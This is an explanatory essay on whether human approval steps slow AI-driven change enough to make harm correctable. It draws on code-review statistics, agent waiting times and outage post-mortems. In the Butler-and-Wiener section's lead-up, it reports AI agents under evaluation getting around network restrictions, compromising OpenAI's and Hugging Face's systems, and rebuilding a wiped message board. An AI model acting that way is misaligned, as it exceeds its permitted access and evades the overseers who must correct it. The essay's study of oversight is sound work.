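# Human working pace as a limit on how fast AI changes the world

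## Why would keeping people in charge of each action slow AI down, and why would that be safer?

Human working pace is the rate at which people can read, decide and approve in ordinary work. It matters to AI safety because AI systems can now write software, correct accounts and answer customers far faster than people can check the results. Many safety proposals require a person to start or approve each consequential action. The familiar reason is that the person may spot a mistake. A less discussed reason is that people are slow. The system changes nothing while it waits for a decision, so people have more time to notice harm and undo it.

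Suppose an online shop wants to change how its checkout page calculates delivery charges. An AI system could draft the change for a developer to read and release. Or the shop could give the whole job to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself rather than only answering. The agent writes the change, releases it, checks the sales figures and starts on the next one. The code might be the same either way, but the developer has other work to do and releases perhaps five changes on a good day, while the agent can release five in the time the developer takes to read one. If the third change charges customers twice, the developer will probably hear about it before releasing the tenth, but in the same time the agent may have added forty more changes on top of it.

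Those forty changes matter because they make the mistake harder to undo. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that chooses an outside software component and immediately writes code and tests that rely on it. A developer who reviews the finished work can still reject the choice, but would have to redo much of what followed. Pausing before the choice took effect would have taken less work, though they add that a pause can come too early, before anyone knows enough to decide well.

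In what follows, an operator is a person who directs AI systems and starts or approves what they do, like the shop's developer. A human step is a point at which a person must start or approve an action before it takes effect. A rate limit is a cap on how much may change per unit of time, whether the changes are good or bad. The correction window is the time between a change taking effect and its harm becoming too widespread or costly to undo.

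Requiring a person to approve each action provides a check on the AI system and also limits how fast it can act. The speed limit doesn't depend on the person's judgement. A reviewer who approves everything but takes ten minutes over each item still holds the system to six actions an hour. In practice, though, a reviewer who stops reading also gets quicker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. Each approval then takes a second or two, which removes most of the delay as well as most of the scrutiny.

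### The argument in six premises

The claim that human slowness makes AI safer needs all of the following, or something close to them.

1. The human step takes real time. Operators need minutes or hours to decide, and they cannot shrink this to seconds without ceasing to decide at all.
2. One approved action changes only a little. Its reach, which is the number of people, machines or transactions it affects, is small enough that a single bad action does limited damage.
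3. The number of operators does not cancel the delay. Each person may be slow while the aggregate rate, the total change per day that all operators produce together, is very high.
4. An approval covers one action or a few. Under batch approval, a single human decision authorises many actions, for instance through a standing permission, and the agent need not wait between them.
5. Rivals do not drop the step. If a firm that removes its human steps takes customers from firms that keep them, the careful firms stay slow and the market as a whole does not.
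6. People use the time gained to find and fix harm.

Even if premises 1 to 5 are all true, they establish only that change is slow. That alone doesn't make it safer, because a harm that nobody looks for does the same damage when it arrives later. Premise 6 connects slowness to safety, and it is a claim about people and institutions more than about AI.

The argument also covers only consequential actions, since nobody could approve everything an AI system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a person into each decision is often impractical, for example in chat applications with millions of users, where decisions happen too quickly. So somebody has to choose which actions count as consequential, and if only a few do, most of the slowdown disappears.

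### Two formulas and an example

Two simple formulas help to keep the premises apart. They are bookkeeping and do not come from the literature. The first gives the aggregate rate:

> Change per day = operators × approvals per operator × actions per approval × reach per action

Premise 1 keeps the second factor small. Premise 2 concerns the last factor, premise 3 the first, and premise 4 the third. Premise 5 is that all of this holds across a whole industry, not just in its most careful firm. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold rise in any one of them undoes a tenfold reduction in another. For example, an operator who approves only thirty actions a day does little to limit the pace of change if each action reaches a million phones.

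The second formula says when people can still put things right:

> Harm is containable when time to detect + time to decide + time to repair < correction window

Slower change is safer because it gives people a longer correction window, the time they have to fix harm before it can no longer be undone. Where harm builds up action by action, this window is roughly the amount of harm people can still undo divided by the amount of harmful change per day.

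Suppose an electricity supplier uses AI to correct customers' bills. Each of its 10 operators approves 30 corrections a day, one at a time, and each correction affects 5 customers' bills, so 1,500 bills change each day. Suppose also that a fault in the AI system spoils every correction, and that the supplier can put right at most 6,000 bills. The correction window, which is the time before the damage exceeds that limit, is then four days. If the supplier needs a day and a half to detect the fault, half a day to decide what to do and a day to repair it, it finishes in three days and contains the harm.

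| Arrangement | Bills changed per day | Correction window | Contained in three days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators, one correction per approval | 1,500 | 4 days | Yes |
| 14 operators, one correction per approval | 2,100 | about 2.9 days | No |
| 100 operators, one correction per approval | 15,000 | 0.4 days | No |
| 10 operators, 40 corrections per approval | 60,000 | 0.1 days | No |

In the second row, four extra operators are enough to close the window before the repair is done, even though no operator works faster and no human step has been removed. Premise 3 can therefore fail without anyone deciding to give up control.

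The example assumes that every correction is wrong. If only one in a hundred were wrong, even the last arrangement would get 600 bills a day wrong and leave a window of ten days. But rare errors are harder to notice, so they would also take longer to detect. The most dangerous error for the supplier is one that is both common and hard to notice.

Some actions, such as paying a fraudster or publishing a secret, become irreversible almost at once, and spacing them out only reduces how many occur. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control irreversible decisions only if they can prevent them beforehand. Its general definition of control, which is close to the second formula, requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". It also proposes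 that AI laboratories publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check.

Detecting a problem can take longer than people expect, because someone has to understand the signal as well as see it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit about two months later. OpenAI's first repair, wiping the message board the agents had been using, also failed, because the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

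### Butler and Wiener

People worried about how fast machines were advancing long before AI. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its advanced machinery after a learned treatise persuaded its people that machines would come to rule them. Butler developed the idea from "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The treatise's author is alarmed by how rapidly machines are turning into something else, though he does not fear the existing ones, and he wants that movement "checked while we can still check it". The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the passage in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a formal study of caps on how fast a technology may scale up.

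Butler wrote about how fast machines develop, while Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about how fast they operate. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later. But they may do so only after the machine has finished its task, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", just as a driver may react too late to avoid hitting a wall.

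His other examples fit the terms of the second formula. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production, which is a failure of detection. The sorcerer's apprentice notices that his enchanted broom will not stop carrying water, but the repair takes too long, and he might drown while he searches his master's library for the right spell.

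Wiener saw human slowness as the danger, while the present-day argument is that it can make AI safer. The two views are compatible because they concern different situations. Wiener's machine keeps running while people try to catch up, so their slowness lengthens only the left-hand side of the second formula. A machine that must wait for a human step is slowed as well, which also lengthens the window on the right. Whether this helps on balance depends on which side grows more. Wiener wrote that where people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. That takes a great deal of foresight, and a speed limit is appealing because it takes less.

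### Who makes the argument now

Software developers make this argument most plainly, probably because they were among the first to hand whole jobs to agents. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, writes that a human "is a bottleneck" because a person can put only so many errors into a program in a day. The errors compound slowly, and when they become painful enough somebody fixes them. A large group of agents removes both the limit on errors and the pain that prompts people to fix them. By his account, two people with agents can reach within weeks a tangled complexity that large companies used to need years to produce. He advises developers to let AI generate only as much code each day as they can review, which ties the rate to human working pace. Zechner built a framework for coding agents and does not oppose the technology, but he acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal.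 The developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the diagnosis, adding that changes people would once have weighed for weeks now land in hours. He was less convinced by Zechner's suggestion that developers write the most important parts by hand.

The wider case for AI tools over autonomous agents rests mainly on control, with speed as one part of it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users cede control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration*, released by a broad coalition in March 2026, calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that amplify people's abilities instead of replacing them. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* makes a similar case for what he calls Tool AI. None of these arguments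 depends on people being slow, so someone could accept all of them and still let an operator approve actions as fast as they can press a button.

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* proposes that agents do routine tasks while people supervise and make the higher-level decisions. This may be enough for control, but it would slow AI less than having people approve each action, because one higher-level decision covers many actions. The proposal therefore makes premise 4 harder to defend even where it works as intended. The article also quotes the best-known objection, from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warned in 2024 that companies, governments and militaries might be forced to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", expect firms to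 keep control for commercial reasons.

In SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026), industry analyst Jason Bloomberg lists review delays and rate limits among the "intentional bottlenecks" that companies might impose on AI agents. He sides with the pessimists, predicting that when these bottlenecks conflict with a company's wish to go faster, the company will choose speed.

### Where each premise could fail

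Premise 1 depends on how much people slow AI-assisted work today, which can be measured. Premise 2 depends on how far one approved change can spread before anyone can react, and premise 3 on how fast things change when millions of people each act at their own pace. Premise 4 is doubtful wherever one approval covers many actions. Premise 5 depends on whether competition leads to the human step being removed. Premises 1 and 5 are both harder to defend in AI research, because laboratories race one another and increasingly use AI to do the work. Butler's worry about the speed of development also applies most directly there.

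Premise 6 needs a different kind of evidence. Slow procedures in government and other institutions show whether delay prevents harm, economic theory shows when going slower is worthwhile, and the history of technology shows whether people corrected the harms of slower change when they had the chance. If the premises about speed fail, engineered limits, such as circuit breakers that halt activity automatically or staged rollouts that begin with a small share of users, might provide the delay instead. Even if every premise holds, the downsides of limiting AI to human pace still need to be considered.

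## How much do people slow AI-assisted work today?

Premise 1, that the human step takes real time, is easiest to check in software development, because developers' tools record when someone proposes a change, when a colleague opens it and when the colleague approves it. Since long before AI, most teams have had a colleague read and approve each proposed change to a program (a "pull request") before it joins the main version. AI agents now write many of these proposals, but people still do most of the reviewing.

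### Approval times at 655 firms

The largest set of timings comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton updated in November 2026. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The records cover 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, which makes it easier to separate the agents' effect from other changes in the industry. Woodruff (2026) summarises the results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

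| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes proposed | +35.7% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% |
| Time from proposal to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time spent actively reviewing | +58.5% |
| Reviewers' comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

"Tasks finished" counts the items teams mark as done in their planning software. Chen and Stratton call the result on this measure borderline, but earlier AI assistants had almost no effect on it.

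Reviewers at these firms did not start approving changes without checking them. Woodruff, who writes about software, had claimed that most teams do this, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Firms also moved people towards reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on writing code fell by 22.7% and the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, but the queue still grew. By Little's law, the number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one waits. With 36% more proposals each waiting 56% longer, roughly twice as many changes are awaiting approval at any moment.

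Firms can't easily speed up code review by hiring more people. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so a team's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the program. Although 79.1% of the firms have AI tools that review code, people still write most of the reviews and comments.

Changes can wait longer for approval without taking effect at a slower rate. If every change takes three days to approve instead of two, and all are approved, the program changes just as fast, only a day later. The correction window grows only if fewer changes take effect each day. Here, finished tasks did lag behind proposals, rising 14% while proposals rose 36%. Woodruff attributes the gap to reviewers catching poor work and sending it back. That is plausible, but developers may also be splitting each task into more proposals than before, in which case reviewers are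 holding back less work than the gap suggests.

Bug reports stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But they count only what people entered in a tracking system, and the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began requiring a senior colleague's approval for such code. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for this kind of tracking are more disciplined than most.

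Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years. If reviewers keep to their current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Human review would hold output to a little over a third of what firms could otherwise produce. That gives firms a reason to drop it, as *The End of Code Review* (2026) already urges. The lower forecast assumes that reviewing stays human and slow for five years.

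Some evidence suggests that reviewers can go faster when an employer insists. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled with human review still in place, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Because that share stayed constant, the firm had to find and undo about twice as many mistakes per developer in the same time.

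### From writing code to releasing software

Approval is only one stage between an idea and a product that reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied all the stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

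One study separated three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They saved 2.8 times as many bundles of edits and proposed 2.5 times as many changes, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases. The gain was smaller at each stage that needed more human effort.

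To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with fresh human effort. How well one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, meaning that they substitute for each other poorly. If the two carry equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, the output of a stage is

> Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

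where X is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). Doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Making X infinite raises it by only 26%. Extra code beyond the first doubling is almost worthless unless people can also do more with it.

The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates how much people slow the work. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the most autonomous agents cannot, by design, release software, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. For the other two generations, the fair comparison is a 140% rise in saved edits against a 30% rise in releases. Counting releases also ignores their size. A team that publishes on the first of every month will publish no more often after adopting AI, even if each release contains far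 more new code, so the amount of change reaching users may have risen by more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues also did not time the people who cause the delay. They infer human bottlenecks from shrinking gains, and Demirer told Eastwood that some of these bottlenecks are technical tasks that people do only because AI is bad at them. This matters for the safety argument because that kind of delay disappears once AI learns the task, unless somebody decides to keep a person doing it.

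Users also limit how quickly AI-assisted work has an effect. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new applications rose by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The public's limited attention also slows the spread of harm, at least for new products, because a faulty app reaches no one if nobody installs it. It does not slow an update to an app that millions of people already have.

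### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, studied its own staff and published the results in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the company's research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Yet the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employee-directed sessions waiting for a person to respond.

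Both can be true because one employee runs many sessions at once, and an agent can start helper agents whose hours the study adds together. The definitions also affect the ratio. In *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the method, Park (2026) explains that agent hours include the time an agent spends using tools but leave out waits of more than 30 minutes, so a ten-minute wait may count as work. Human hours are the number of staff times 40 hours a week. If employees worked 60 hours, the ratio would be four to one.

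The 80% needs more caution because elapsed time includes nights and weekends. If a developer gives an agent a task at six in the evening and replies at nine the next morning, the agent may sit idle for most of those fifteen hours, although the reply takes two minutes. Unless the researchers removed such gaps, the 80% includes them. These gaps do delay the work, but they probably do less for safety than a daytime delay of the same length, when someone might notice a problem.

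Engineers at Anthropic also cannot be checking everything their agents write, so a full review isn't what keeps the agents waiting. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into reading time at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) puts a week of output at 12 hours of reading for an employee in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it, though much of the text is probably intermediate chatter that nobody needs to see.

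People delay the work partly because they have to decide which agent to answer first. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Employees have started to build tools to shorten these delays, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The share of their sessions spent managing agents has risen from 10% to 22%.

Output has risen sharply despite the waiting. Dominguez lists the gains since December 2025: engineers save 5.1 times as many bundles of edits, data scientists run 3.1 times as many database queries, the legal team processes 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople close 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters make 1.4 times as many hires. The smallest gains are in the jobs where a customer or candidate outside the company has to agree. That fits the idea that human decisions set the pace, though demand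 for Anthropic's products and staff also differed between jobs.

All this evidence comes from one company, which sells the product under study, tripled in size in a year and employs people who are unusually keen to use it. Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the agents by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. Output rose after adoption, but the engineers chose when to adopt. They deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than their own. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the study doesn't examine whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent costs Anthropic little, so agents could spend much of their time waiting without causing a large loss.

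### What a faster AI would gain

Amdahl's law converts a share of waiting time into a limit on speed. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about how little extra processors help when part of a calculation has to run in sequence. In a session where people's responses take up a share *w* of the time, suppose the AI becomes *s* times faster at its part and people become *h* times faster at theirs:

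> Speed-up = 1 ÷ (w/h + (1 − w)/s)

If Anthropic's 80% figure is accurate, an agent in a ten-hour session spends eight hours waiting for people and two hours working.

| What changes | Hours for the same work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| The AI works twice as fast | 9 | 1.11 |
| The AI works ten times as fast | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| The AI is infinitely fast | 8 | 1.25 |
| People respond in half the time | 6 | 1.67 |
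| Nobody has to respond | 2 | 5 |
| Nobody has to respond and the AI works ten times as fast | 0.2 | 50 |

As long as people have to respond, no improvement in the AI can make this work more than a quarter faster. But the better the AI gets, the more a firm could speed up the work by removing the human responses. With today's AI, removing them would make the work five times faster. With an AI ten times as fast, removing them would cut the work from 8.2 hours to 0.2, making it 41 times faster.

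Amdahl's law in this form describes a single session, but Anthropic's employees run many at once. If an operator's agents each work for ten minutes and then need five minutes of attention, the operator can handle twelve requests an hour, and three agents are enough to supply them. With ten agents, each gets its turn every fifty minutes, so it spends 80% of its time waiting for or receiving attention, and the seven extra agents don't increase output. Making all ten infinitely fast wouldn't increase it either, because the operator would still handle twelve requests an hour. Output would double if the operator needed only two and a half minutes per request.

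So the 80% alone is poor evidence of how slow people are. People who start more agents than they can attend to will keep most of them waiting, however quickly they answer. To judge premise 1, we would want to know how long an operator spends on each request and how much an agent does between requests.

### Delays that no person causes

Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which coding agents built eleven features of a phone app, one after another. Another agent approved the plans and accepted the finished work, so no person had to. The job took 14.6 hours, and the AI model was working for only 26% of that time. Much of the rest was spent compiling the program, running tests and checking the app in a simulated phone. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would have finished the job only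 about 1.35 times as fast. This was one developer and one app, and about a tenth of the time may be misclassified. Still, it shows that removing the human step doesn't let an agent work as fast as its model can run. The delays were also easy to reduce, and after a few changes the next run produced twice as many features.

Delays in the physical world are harder to shrink. Concrete needs weeks to reach its full design strength, and a trial that follows patients for a year takes at least that long. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents picked better hypotheses but took just as long to test each one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might in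 a purely digital field, and in 902 units when each test took 100, as in a laboratory.

Luuk then added an approval delay to some of the steps. In the digital setting, this cut a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The ordinary agent wastes most of its time on bad hypotheses, so waiting for approval adds relatively little. The intelligent agent wastes almost no time on them, so waiting soon takes up most of its time, as Amdahl's law predicts. However, Luuk chose the length of the delay, so the simulation estimates the effect of an approval delay if people imposed one, but not whether they would.

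Physical delays have a safety advantage over human ones because an impatient manager cannot remove them. For this reason, Luuk recommends designs that put "physics in the loop". But software, finance and communication, where AI already moves fastest, lack physical delays, so only human steps could slow AI there.

### Work that nobody has timed

In software, premise 1 holds in a limited sense. People take time over approvals, and at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, they took more time as the number of proposals grew. But the limit is quite flexible under pressure. Finished tasks rose 14% across those firms, proposed changes doubled where an employer demanded it, and Anthropic's engineers now save five times as many edits as in December 2025. Human working pace slows the growth in output, but it did not keep output at its pre-AI level in any of these cases.

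Applying these figures to other work would be risky. Demirer and colleagues warn against it because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. For most other industries, the evidence consists of interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for instance, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, which suggests that firms may move or remove human steps as they go. But interviews cannot measure how long delays were before and after a reorganisation.

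No comparable measurements exist for much of the work where a bad action would hurt people directly, such as paying invoices, deciding benefit claims, prescribing drugs and switching parts of a power grid. Measurements from software could overstate or understate how much people slow this work. A code reviewer has to understand the code before approving it, while a clerk who sees a supplier's name and an amount can press "approve" in two seconds. But a prescription for an unusual drug may need a consultation and a second signature. The electricity supplier's billing corrections are probably more like the clerk's work than the reviewer's. If so, the operators could easily manage several hundred approvals a day, and the supplier chose to limit them to thirty.

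## How far can one approved change spread before anyone can react?

Premise 2, that one approved action changes only a little, holds for most of what operators approve. A clerk who approves a wrong correction to one bill affects one household. The premise is weakest for software that many machines share. The companies that run such software often publish post-mortems, which are detailed accounts of what broke and when. We can learn from these how bad the damage can get and how long people have to react. We can't learn how often an approved change does wide damage, because post-mortems leave out the many harmless changes the same companies release every day.

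### A file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. In 2024, new versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files describing new attack techniques, which skipped these stages so that customers could respond to new threats quickly.

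On 19 July 2024, a file released by CrowdStrike made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file hit about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

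The file had passed CrowdStrike's checks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for this type of file, which listed 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. A file that used the 21st field would make the program read memory beyond the end of its list and crash Windows. No file did so for almost five months, because the earlier files, like the 12 automated test cases, accepted any value in that field. The template passed a stress test in March, and four files that used it caused no problems. The automated validator, which was also written to expect 21 values, then accepted the July file, and CrowdStrike released it, relying on those earlier successes.

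A single computer had almost no correction window, in the containment formula's terms, because it crashed soon after the file arrived. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) warned that some machines might not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Customers had to follow a list of steps on those machines instead.

For all the customers together, the window depends on how many crashed machines they could cope with. If that number was one million and the file spread at an even pace, the window was about nine minutes. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and withdraw the file, so it would have missed the window even if repairs had taken no time. About 99% of the computers were back online by 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. If half of the 8.5 million machines needed fifteen minutes of a person's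 attention each, undoing that one release took about a million hours of work.

Approving the file more slowly would not have given anyone more time to react after its release. If the release had waited a week for a signature, the computers would have crashed on 26 July instead. A reviewer might have found the mismatch during that week, but the benefit would have come from better checking rather than the delay itself.

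### Changes that spread in seconds

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It checks new software in stages, starting with employees' own traffic, and automatically returns to the old version if something looks wrong. Changes to settings had no such safeguards. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that a new setting reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

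On 18 November 2025, engineers changed access permissions in one of Cloudflare's databases. Cloudflare (2025) explained that day that the change caused a query to return duplicates. The query ran every five minutes and built a list of traits for a model that detects bots. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the traffic-handling software on each server crashed when it grew beyond the software's limit of 200.

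Engineers made the database change at 11:05 UTC, customers' websites began to fail between 11:20 and 11:28, and an automated test caught the problem at 11:31. The engineers then took two hours to become confident about the cause. Their caution made this harder, because they were changing the database one part at a time. The query produced a good list on some runs and a bad one on others, so the whole network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which did not run on Cloudflare's network, happened to go down as well. Engineers stopped the bad list at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again six minutes later.

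The second outage came on 5 December, when engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The main change went out gradually, but it was incompatible with an internal testing tool that no customer relied on, so the engineers switched the tool off. They followed the standard procedure, but the off-switch used the instant channel, and nobody had applied it to that type of rule before. Using it this way exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

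The change went out at 08:47 and had reached Cloudflare's whole network by 08:48. Alerts arrived at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11 and everything worked again at 09:12. During the outage, websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Twenty-five minutes is a fast recovery by most standards, but the change had finished spreading before anyone knew there was a problem.

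Google's failure of 12 June 2025 began with a code change on 29 May, according to Google's report, which Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprinted in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The change added a feature to the system that checks whether each request is within a customer's quota. Google released it carefully, region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy entry existed, and none did yet. On 12 June an entry with blank fields arrived, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The quota checks then crashed in every region.

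Google called that entry an automated quota update, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, so perhaps nobody approved it individually. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new feature had an off-switch, but it took 40 minutes to take effect everywhere. In some large regions, the restarting programs then overloaded a database they all needed, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

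### Knight Capital and AWS

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, reconstructed its collapse in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight spent several days installing new trading code on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting reused by the new code switched the old code back on. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling.

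On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but staff did not usually read those messages. After the opening, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw the positions build up almost at once, but Knight had no automatic stop and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send bad orders too. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Wiener's warning about criticism that comes too late applies here, because the system kept trading while people worked out what it was doing.

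The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the loss. The check would have worked because a second person looked at the installation, even if only briefly.

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began in an automated system rather than with an approved change. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the system runs several copies of a program in parallel to update the internet addresses of a widely used database service. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to.

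AWS engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. Other services had built up backlogs by then, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. Requiring people to approve each update would hardly have been practical, because AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of such records for this one service. AWS did better at limiting how far the failure spread. Most of it stayed in one region, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them.

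The table counts time from when the faulty change took effect. For Google and Knight, that is when the dormant fault began to do damage.

| Incident | What people had started or approved | Time to spread | Noticed | Stopped | Repaired | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Release of a detection file | Up to 78 min | Within 78 min | 78 min | About 99% within 11 days | 8.5 million computers |
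| Cloudflare, 18 Nov 2025 | Database permission change | Seconds for each bad list | 26 min | 3 h 19 min | 6 h | Most of its core traffic |
| Cloudflare, 5 Dec 2025 | Switching off a test tool | 1 min | 3 min | 24 min | 25 min | 28% of its web traffic |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code released two weeks earlier | Seconds | 2 min | 40 min | Up to 2 h 40 min | Customers worldwide |
| Knight Capital, Aug 2012 | Installing code on servers | Immediate | Almost at once | 45 min | Could only absorb the loss | Over $460 million |
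| AWS, Oct 2025 | Nothing | Immediate | Almost at once | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min | Mainly one region |

The changes spread faster than people could have reacted. Apart from the three hours in Cloudflare's first outage, these people did not react especially slowly.

The approved changes also looked minor. An engineer who switches off an internal test tool has little reason to think that a quarter of the company's traffic depends on it. If a rule required approval only for a list of consequential actions, whoever wrote the list would probably have left off several of these changes.

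### Was AI involved?

None of these companies blamed AI-written code. The most direct test of premise 2 would be a case in which a person approved an AI-written change that then spread across a large service, but no operator has confirmed one. When the *Financial Times* linked Amazon's outages of March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of them. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, argues that AI-written code is a growing danger but concedes that nobody can point to an outage it caused. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a report in which four in five organisations had suffered outages from AI code. Both claims may be right, since most outages are too small for anyone to publish a post-mortem.

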